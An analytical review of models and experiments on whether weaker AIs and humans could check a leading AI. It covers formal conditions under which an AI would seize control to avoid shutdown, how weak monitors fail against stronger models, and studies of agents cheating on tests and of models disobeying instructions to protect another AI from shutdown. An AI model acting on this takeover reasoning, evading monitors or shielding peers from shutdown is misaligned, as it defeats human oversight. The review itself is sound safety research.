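The result depends on strong assumptions, including that an AI can supply itself without limit and that every product is worth the same per dollar however much the buyer already has. In reality, a system with limited hardware may buy from a less capable one to save its own time for more valuable work. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring him, because typing would take time away from surgery. The model also has only one general kind of product. Cai and colleagues leave different products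 and growth in the money supply to future work.

Their agents also care only about the very long run. Suppose an agent instead values next period's benefit at 90 percent of this period's. A dollar that it keeps spending on its own products every period is then worth ten times the benefit of one period. If an AI's products were more than ten times as good, the agent would do better to spend the dollar on those, even though it would never get the dollar back, just as a sick person might reasonably spend all her savings on a cure. Nobody in the model can use force, so it can show when withholding trade is useless, but not whether a self-sufficient AI would leave the others alone.

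### When an AI gains by fighting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would fight the people who can switch it off. The AI receives one unit of reward in each period while it runs. If it cooperates, people may shut it down in any period with probability d. It can instead pay a one-off cost K to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. Fighting pays when

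K < δ / (1 − δ) − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − d)),

where δ is again the discount factor. The first term on the right is the value of running for ever, starting in the next period. The second is the value of cooperating until somebody shuts the AI down.

An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period would fight if it expected to lose less than 48.75 periods of reward by fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the limit falls to about 3.7 periods. If each of ten weaker systems could inflict a loss of 5 periods, their total of 50 would be just enough to deter the more patient AI. If one system dropped out, the total would fall to 45 and the AI would fight.

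The formula also shows that a threat of shutdown can provoke an attack. If people never shut the AI down, it has no reason to fight even when fighting has no other downside, because it would give up one period's reward and gain nothing. For the patient AI, reducing the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the limit from 48.75 to about 32. A coalition therefore gives the leader a reason to attack if it might switch the leader off at any time, however the leader behaves, but not if the leader can reliably avoid punishment by not coercing anyone.

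Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out one of the main ways to deter an attempt. Suppose failure instead means permanent shutdown. The patient AI would then need about a 51 percent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile if the attempt itself did not reduce its payoff, and about 71 percent if the attempt reduced it by 20 units. A coalition could therefore deter the AI by lowering its chance of success, even if the coalition could not do 48.75 units of damage to an AI that had already taken over.

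Saklakov uses this model of the AI's choice to argue that peace with people is unstable unless the AI expects fighting to leave it worse off. If it doesn't, people who know that have a reason to shut it down first. The argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives and that humanity acts as one decision-maker facing one AI. People who were unsure of the AI's incentives, or disagreed about them, might wait.

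For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that if even one of them would lose nothing by trying to seize power, it could destabilise the whole system. The conjecture leaves out that the other AIs could promise to punish that one and, if enough of them kept the promise, raise K until fighting was no longer in its interest. Saklakov leaves a full analysis to future work and notes that rivalry could also make matters worse, since one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans early to get ahead of the other.

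## Models of how large a lead must be

The models of collective punishment treat the damage each member can do to the leader as given. This damage depends on how far better systems can make up for fewer chips and how quickly a head start produces better systems. Models of combat help answer the first question by describing how quality trades off against numbers, and models of growth help answer the second.

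### Quality against numbers

During the First World War, the Russian officer M. Osipov and the English engineer Frederick Lanchester separately worked out equations for how two armies wear each other down. Suppose the leader has A units, the coalition has B, and each leader unit disables q opponents in the time a coalition unit takes to disable one.

Lanchester's linear law applies when each unit can fight only one opponent at a time, like swordsmen in a narrow pass. Spare soldiers have to wait behind the front line. The coalition then loses q units for every unit the leader loses, so the leader wins if qA > B.

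Lanchester's square law applies when every unit can aim at any opponent from a distance. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still shooting:

dA/dt = −B and dB/dt = −qA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives qA dA = B dB, so qA² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. The leader therefore wins if qA² > B². Numbers matter more here because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

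Suppose the leader holds 20 percent of the world's computing power and the coalition holds 80 percent, with each percent counted as one unit. Under the linear law, the leader wins if each of its units is worth more than 4 of the coalition's. Under the square law, each must be worth more than 16, because 80² is 16 times 20². If only half the coalition fights, the leader faces 40 units, and the thresholds fall to 2 and 4.

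A leader that barely wins loses nearly all its hardware. To win and keep nine tenths of it, the leader would need each of its units to be worth 40 of the coalition's under the linear law and about 84 under the square law. A coalition with no hope of winning a war may therefore still be able to deter one, since p × C can exceed G.

Under the square law, a leader also gains by fighting its opponents one at a time. Suppose the leader has 20 units and the coalition consists of ten systems with 8 units each. If the leader attacks them in turn while the rest stay out, each of its units needs to be worth only 1.6 of theirs, compared with 16 if they all fight together. Under the linear law, the figure is 4 in both cases. Lanchester illustrated this with Nelson's plan for Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46, a clear disadvantage under the square law. But he planned to send 32 ships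 against one half of the enemy fleet while 8 held off the other half, which gave him a slight advantage because 32² + 8² is slightly more than 23² + 23².

Real battles support the laws only loosely. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that a version of the square law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima, but Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes concluded in 2004 that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes particularly well. Analysts still use such models. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* reports on a RAND Corporation study in which 950 cheap drones beat better ones in a model dating from the First World War, presumably Lanchester's. Under the square law, 95 drones could beat those 950 only if each was more than 100 times as effective as one of the cheap drones.

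### When one breach decides everything

Armies in Lanchester's equations lose strength gradually. A conflict between AIs could instead be decided by a single break-in that nobody notices until every copy of a system has stopped working or changed sides. If all of a member's chips run the same software, one flaw can expose them all, and doubling the number of chips adds no protection. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, the RAND study also treats cyber attack against cyber defence, and hiding against finding, as contests separate from quantity against quality.

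In cyber conflict, extra investment on both sides may favour attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that an article in War on the Rocks describes as "offensive-then-defensive scaling". The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain the idea in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several will shape the future. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will succeed. If the defender finds nearly all the flaws, the attacker has little left to use.

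For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same independent chance of finding any given one. If that chance is 1 percent, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each side has a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker is almost certain to find one that the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, the attacker's chance of doing so drops to about 10 percent. But a small difference in skill can still matter a great deal when the defences are nearly complete. A leader that finds every flaw has about a 63 percent chance of finding one missed by a defender that finds each with 99 percent probability.

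Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts openings for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term, partly because AI improves detection. A leader that was ahead only in the short term might still have time to use its lead.

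An advantage for defenders would shift Lanchester's thresholds. Suppose whichever side defends fights three times as effectively. To defeat the whole coalition by attacking it, the leader then needs units each worth 12 of the coalition's under the linear law, or 48 under the square law. If the coalition attacks to punish the leader, the leader can hold out with units worth only about 1.3 under the linear law, or 5.3 under the square law. Between the two thresholds for each law, neither side can defeat the other, so the coalition is safe from conquest but can't punish the leader by attacking it. The coalition would have to rely on withholding what the leader needs.

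### From a lead in time to a lead in strength

A lead in time changes these results only by making the leader's units more effective. If the effectiveness of each unit doubles every T months, and the others reach each level L months after the leader, then each of the leader's units is 2^(L/T) times as effective as one of theirs. With a lag of 4 months, it is twice as effective if T is 4 months, 4 times if T is 2 months, and 16 times if T is 1 month.

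With 20 percent of the computing power, the leader draws level with its opponents at these lags:

| Opponents and law | Multiple | Lag if T = 4 months | Lag if T = 2 months | Lag if T = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole coalition, linear | 4 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Whole coalition, square | 16 | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Half the coalition, linear | 2 | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
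| Half the coalition, square | 4 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Millidge argues that a leader pulls away if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the nearest rival. In this example, the doubling time must be less than half the lead under the linear law and less than a quarter of it under the square law. Some early theorists expected doublings to take seconds or hours, because they assumed an AI would think at the speed of a computer chip, which runs billions of cycles a second. Millidge points out that today's AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second. He also thinks the returns to self-improvement may diminish, in which case followers would catch up instead of staying a fixed distance behind.

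The table assumes that effectiveness per unit doubles every T months, but nobody appears to have measured that. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as effective in a fight as its predecessor. So even when researchers can measure the lag between two developers, they cannot simply put a doubling time from a benchmark into the formula.

If growth speeds up, the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 4 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With a lag of 4 months, each of the leader's units is worth 2 of the others' after 4 months, nearly 5 after 7 months, and more than 16 about three weeks later. This pattern would produce infinitely many doublings within 8 months, so it has to break down.

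If growth stops at a limit, the followers catch up. With a doubling time of 1 month and a lag of 4 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 16 when it reaches the limit. A month later the factor is 8, and after four months the lead is gone.

Leaks also shorten the lag. If the others can copy anything the leader developed more than 2 months ago, they are never more than 2 months behind. With a doubling time of 1 month, the multiple then falls from 16 to 4.

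### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought that since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so he put the chance that a single project or AI would get such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

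No country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so his historical premise rests on imagined wars between countries from different decades. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he writes that his main mistake came in a later step, where he confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

In Kokotajlo's simplified model, each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, and either publishes them or keeps them secret. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader stays the same length of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect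 is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

Under the lag formula, if effectiveness doubles every ten years, a one-year lead makes the leader's units about 7 percent better. Suppose progress then becomes ten times as fast, so that effectiveness doubles every year. If the leader is still a year ahead, its units are twice as good as the others'. But if the lag has shrunk to a tenth of a year, they are still only about 7 percent better. General progress does not turn a modest lead into a decisive one unless the leader produces much of that progress itself.

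Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. He added that such a company would not have to defeat the US government in a war if it could take control of the government through lobbying and activism.

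### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Countries that grow by the same percentage every year keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all human work, a country could use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then get faster as an economy got larger. Davidson represents this with the equation

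Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets how fast growth accelerates.

For example, two trading blocs might start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, with k chosen so that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after ten years. The larger bloc would have 67 percent of the total after five years, 86 percent after nine, and 98 percent about five weeks before the ten years end. Physical limits would stop actual growth before then, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

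In the model, a leader with less than half of world output cannot outgrow a coalition of weaker parties that trade with one another, because their combined economy is larger and grows faster. Davidson puts the United States at about a quarter of world output. He thinks it could pass half if it led in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

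Davidson thinks copying is the most serious obstacle to outgrowing the world. Other countries have most of the world's workers and factories, so American AI companies could earn a lot by, for example, showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Many of the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made these companies richer. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might do that, or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

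Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that people would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, even if AIs were inventing things 100 times as fast as before. Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention, it should speed up copying too. They partly resolved the disagreement when they noticed that Kokotajlo was imagining followers without comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's.

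Under the formula, the leader's advantage depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with invention. Suppose effectiveness doubles every 12 months and copying takes 12 months, so the leader has a multiple of 2. If invention and copying both become 12 times as fast, the multiple is still 2. If only invention speeds up, the multiple rises to 2¹², or 4,096.

Davidson estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, an AI project six months behind would have about a millionth of the leader's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). At that rate, the leader's effective compute would double about every nine days. If strength in a conflict grew equally fast, a lead of just over five weeks would make the leader 16 times as strong. But Davidson thought a millionfold difference in effective compute might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also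 think four times as fast and are much cleverer. This suggests that usefulness grows more slowly than effective compute, though the leader would still be far ahead.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether existing companies could hold the leader back. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes machines that chip manufacturers cannot easily replace. Davidson suggested ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could steal ASML's data, hire away its staff, buy the firm or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. ASML may be one of the companies best placed to boycott the leader, since most other suppliers have competitors.

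Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. He imagines that it acquires factories, machines and other physical capital worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month for nine months, it reaches $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected that soon after human-level AI arrived, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI software might improve enormously before the company began to expand.

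These calculations don't account for other countries using force to stop the leader. The ten weaker systems agree to punish only coercion, so their pact would never take effect if the leader grew without threatening anyone.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a model in which timing alone decides the outcome. The first of two AIs prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the other prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

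attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, it is ready on day 18 and survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, it has no chance. Both AIs need the same time to become capable of fighting, so the speed of takeoff makes no difference in this model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff speed would matter if the chance of success depended on how capable each AI was when the attack came.

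They think attacks probably take less time to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. The first AI would then win even with almost no lead. Restricting both AIs' resources could help the defender. Suppose the attack takes 100 days to prepare, the defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 days after the attacker. The defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarcity makes both tasks take 50% longer, the attack is ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126.

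A more detailed version lets the AI decide whether to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the others alone at 50, and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks when it has more than a 50 percent chance of success. If sanctions would lower the value of failure to −100, it needs more than a 75 percent chance. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than doing nothing, any chance of success is enough.

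More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to win the race against each of them. If it had an independent 80 percent chance against each of ten rivals, it would defeat them all only about 11 percent of the time. If the rivals all relied on the same defence, its chance of defeating them all could be close to 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in varied systems, but warn that variety could make it harder to align them all with human interests using one method. They also expect AIs that are unsure of their rank to choose defence, because a stronger rival might destroy an AI preparing an attack.

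The model counts any outcome in which at least two AIs survive as multipolar. Survival is a weaker condition than being able to check the leader, since an AI with a good defence might protect only itself. The model also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the model is poorly suited to conflicts between AIs and humans, which would probably look more like conventional wars.

### How long the coalition has

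The coalition has a deadline only when the leader improves faster than the rest. If the leader's effectiveness doubles every T₁ months and the others' every T₂ months, the multiple itself doubles every

1 / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) months.

If the leader's effectiveness doubles every month and the others' every two months, the multiple doubles every two months. A leader that starts with a multiple of 2 reaches 4 after two months and 16 after six. A coalition with 80 percent of the computing power therefore has two months to act under the linear law and six under the square law. If the coalition takes one month to notice the growing lead and two more to agree on a response, it is one month too late under the linear law but still has three months left under the square law.

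A larger coalition can check the leader for longer, but recruiting more members takes time. Under the square law in this example, half the coalition could check the leader for only the first two months, while the whole coalition could for six. Waiting for the other half makes sense only if they will join before the six months are over. A small group that is ready early may be more useful than a large one that needs a year of negotiations.

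The coalition may also misjudge how much time it has. Kokotajlo expects leading AI companies to become more secretive as progress speeds up. If a leader's effectiveness doubles every month and it reveals each system three months after starting to use it, the coalition sees a system only an eighth as effective as the leader's current best. The coalition could then believe the multiple was 2 when it was already 16.

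The members could agree in advance to act when a measurable quantity, such as the leader's share of computing power, passes a certain level, rather than wait for an open threat. They could then share their research, stop selling chips to the leader, insist on control over some of its hardware or, as some strategists propose, threaten to sabotage its training runs. If effectiveness doubles every month, cutting the lag from 4 months to 2 by sharing research lowers the multiple from 16 to 4. Restrictions that slow everyone's progress to one doubling every two months also lower it to 4 if the lag stays at 4 months.

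A leader that expects to lose its advantage may attack first, so the coalition would probably be safer preparing its defences before announcing any restrictions. However, preparations that take years would be of little use against a lead that becomes decisive in months.

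## Experiments that set weaker AI systems against stronger ones

Researchers have measured how weaker models behave in narrower settings, such as how often a weaker model catches a stronger one in a game, how much it loses in a bargain, and whether it protects another model from being shut down. Nobody has measured how much more effective a leader's units would be in a conflict between AIs.

### What a rating gap predicts

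The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the weaker player has rating W and the stronger has rating S, the weaker player wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S − W) / 400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points below an opponent wins about 24 percent of the time, a player 400 points below wins about 9 percent, and a player 800 points below wins about 1 percent. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings.

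Ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, and every 400 points multiplies strength by ten. Strength here means only the odds in a game between two players, so a player 400 points ahead wins ten games for each one it loses. The formula doesn't predict whether that player could beat ten weaker opponents working together.

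### Weaker guards against stronger opponents

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to study how well weaker AIs can oversee stronger ones. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. Most of the models played each other in four games, and Engels and colleagues calculated one rating for each model's skill as the guard and another for its skill as the guard's opponent.

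| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find and vote out a single hidden killer | 13.5 percent |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-played story | 9.4 percent |

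These win rates are estimates. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues had to extrapolate from their results to a gap of 400. They also let the guards work in stages where that helped, with a weak model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

In Debate, a judge who guessed at random would be right 50 percent of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. This makes Debate look like the guards' best game, even though a judge 400 points behind the debaters seems to learn very little from them.

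The results also differ because general ability helps the two sides by different amounts, and because some games favour one side even when both are equally able. Suppose each extra point of general rating adds half a point of skill at the game, for both guards and opponents. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in general ability is then 200 points behind in the game, and wins 24 percent of the time. If the rules also give the guard a 200-point advantage, it wins half the time.

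In Backdoor Code, the rules favoured the guard, but opponents gained more from general ability than guards did, because more of the faults written by stronger models worked. Guards caught working faults about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them. The opponents' advantage should therefore stop growing once nearly all their faults work, which makes the 10 percent estimate doubtful. However, the faults were simpler than real ones, and future models may learn to hide them better.

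In Debate and Wargames, by contrast, models with greater general ability were better guards but hardly better opponents. If this held more widely, a coalition's success would depend more on its own members' ability than on how far ahead the leader was. But the debaters had to argue against each other, and two AIs trying to deceive the judge might not. In Wargames, a third model made up the story and decided who had won, so the results may reflect that model's bias toward certain stories as much as either player's skill.

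Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance. Engels and colleagues tested their method on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who moves first can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has learned this strategy, a far more intelligent opponent can't play any better than it does. A leader's general superiority would matter less if the coalition could make its security depend on tasks of this kind, such as checking a short mathematical proof.

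Working in stages helps only when the rules favour the guard. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally and the opponent is 400 points ahead. If the rules favour neither side, a single guard wins 9 percent of the time, while two stages of 200 points each succeed only 6 percent of the time, because both have to work. If the rules give the guard an advantage worth 400 points, one stage succeeds 50 percent of the time and two succeed 58 percent. Each stage also needs a system of intermediate ability that the guards can trust after checking it, and no such system would exist if the leading system were far ahead of all the others.

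### What extra checkers add

In Backdoor Code, the guard judged each program five times and went with the majority. A majority vote improves on a single judgment only if each judgment is right more than half the time. Suppose five independent checkers each spot a fault 40 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless case 5 percent of the time. The result depends on how many alarms the group requires before it acts:

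| Alarms required | Faults caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 92 percent | 23 percent |
| Two of five | 66 percent | 2 percent |
| Three of five | 32 percent | 0.1 percent |

Requiring a majority of the five checkers to raise an alarm catches fewer faults than using one checker alone. Acting on any single alarm catches nearly all the faults, but most of the alarms may be false. If 10 cases in 1,000 contain a fault, this rule catches about 9 of them and flags about 224 harmless cases. Requiring two alarms catches about 7 and flags about 22 harmless cases.

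False alarms also weaken a sanction as a deterrent, because deterrence depends on how much coercion raises the chance of a sanction. Coercion raises it by about 70 percentage points if one alarm is enough, 64 if the coalition requires two and 32 if it requires three. If the sanction would do 200 in damage and coercion would gain the leader 100, the increase has to be more than 50 points to deter the leader. The coalition could then require two alarms, but not three.

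These calculations assume that the checkers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the faults are invisible to every checker, and that each checker has a two in three chance of spotting any other fault. Each still catches 40 percent of all faults, but five of them with a one-alarm rule catch 60 percent instead of 92, and adding more checkers would not improve on that.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

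Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. To find out whether they also fail together, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

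The score is 0 if two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 if they agree completely. For example, two independent models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82 percent of them. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 91 percent score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

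Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. People building a coalition of checkers would probably want its members to be as capable as possible, but such members could share more mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of having several checkers.

In another experiment, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of it arose because accurate models resemble each other, but the effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. A checker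 that resembles the stronger model may therefore be too lenient with it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors here too, even when they came from different companies.

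Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever they had got the question wrong. Weaker AIs might likewise raise false alarms about a superior system because they don't understand what it is doing, as well as missing real faults.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview from anyone, whereas independent rankings would have left out only 0.3 percent. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because some applicants were a poor match for the job, but adding models still prevented far fewer shared rejections than it would have if the models had judged independently.

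Both studies used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and two models that get the same question wrong might not miss the same sign of a plot. Still, the results suggest that a coalition shouldn't count five models from five companies as five independent checkers. Checkers with different information, such as people who inspect the leader's power use or bank records, may help more than another language model.

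### Bargaining with a stronger agent

The leader can also try to win over coalition members, so it matters how well weaker models defend their interests in a negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of cars, houses and electronic devices. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Weak sellers accepted prices that were on average 9.5 percent lower than two strong agents would have agreed on, and 14 percent lower in the worst case. Weak buyers paid up to about 2 percent more than two strong agents would have agreed on.

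These percentages refer to prices, so a seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a seller has costs of 70 and two strong agents would agree on a price of 100, a price 14 percent lower cuts its profit from 30 to 16. The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. The smaller Qwen model agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12 percent of cases and to sell below cost in about 8 percent, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

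Newer results suggest that the worst mistakes mostly disappear above a certain level of ability. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group accepted money-losing contracts 19.2 percent of the time, while the middle and top groups did so at most 0.6 percent of the time. A coalition member that sometimes accepts a loss would be easy to bribe, but this weakness seems to depend more on the member's own competence than on how far it is behind the leader. A simple program that rejects unprofitable deals might be enough to fix it.

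Liang and Xu found that the most important factor in how the two sides divided the gains was how patient each agent was instructed to be, rather than how skilled it was. A less capable member could therefore bargain fairly well if its principal told it not to hurry. However, a member under threat may not have time to wait, and the leader could make delay harmful to it.

Models also seem bad at using a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some of the models playing buyers and sellers had better alternatives to a deal, or less pressure to reach one quickly. They largely ignored these advantages, and tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. A leader that understood its own power would probably get more from weaker systems than these models did. The models couldn't threaten anything worse than walking away, so the experiments didn't test how a weak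 model would respond to coercion.

### Winning people over

The leader may find it easier to persuade the humans in charge of a coalition member than to bargain with that member's AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

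In a test with real money, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words in under a second, while human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Limiting how much the leader can write to each principal might therefore protect a coalition to some extent, provided the leader can't use human allies to avoid the limits. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

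Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would limit slow changes in public opinion, but a leading AI might only need officials to hesitate for a day while it acts.

A small difference in persuasion can matter a lot when a coalition needs most of its members. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. Suppose ten principals oppose the leader, seven must stay opposed for the sanction to work, and the leader has an independent 48 percent chance of winning over each. At least seven stay opposed about 21 percent of the time. If the leader's chance is instead 29 percent, the middle of the human range, at least seven stay opposed about 68 percent of the time. Real principals with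 a lot at stake would probably be harder to persuade than survey participants.

The experiments pitted AI against humans, not stronger AIs against weaker ones, and participants heard from only one persuader at a time. Buterin suggested giving each person a slightly weaker AI as an adviser. To test this, an experiment would have to let the adviser answer the persuader's claims during the conversation.

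### Whether models report or protect one another

The arguments about alliances between AIs depend partly on whether a weaker AI would inform on another. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) describes earlier work, *The Sentinel's Dilemma*, in which an AI agent discovered a communication channel in folder names and reported the coordination. But the agent had been assigned to spy and report, so this is weak evidence about whether a coalition member would report a plot it came across by chance. If models differ in how readily they report, one reliable reporter can be more useful than many unreliable ones. If nine agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one reports it is 61 percent, which is lower than that of a single agent that reports 90 percent of the time. Plotters who knew which agent was reliable would avoid confiding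 in it.

A weaker AI that learns of misconduct might also copy it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, because one automatic test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a fourth agent controlled by the researchers admitted in the team chat that it had cheated.

When the fourth agent stayed silent, 62.9 percent of the other agents cheated. The figure was 66.2 percent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 percent when it said it had honestly reported the faulty test, so an honest example made more difference than a dishonest one. Telling teams that a human auditor read the chat doubled how often agents discussed their tasks, which they had been instructed not to do.

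*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested situations closer to a sanction, where following a user's instructions would harm another AI. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a case in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other AI by disobeying their instructions, although nobody had asked them to protect it. They did so more often if it had cooperated with them before. The highest rate was 99 percent, but typical rates were lower. The models sometimes protected even an AI that they recognised as uncooperative. If real systems behaved similarly, some coalition members might refuse to help switch off a leader they had worked with.

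The researchers are not sure why the models did this. They suggest that the models may be copying human behaviour, may dislike harming other agents in general, or may have "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). An AI that dislikes harming any agent might refuse to punish the leader, but it might also refuse to help the leader hurt others. Solidarity among AIs would be worse for humans. The models may also have treated the tests as fiction, especially since OpenBrain is the name of the company in *AI 2027*.

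A model that refuses to shut down another AI might still be willing to report what that AI had done. A coalition could then get useful warnings from the model but would have to rely on others to carry out the punishment.

### A leader with months to act

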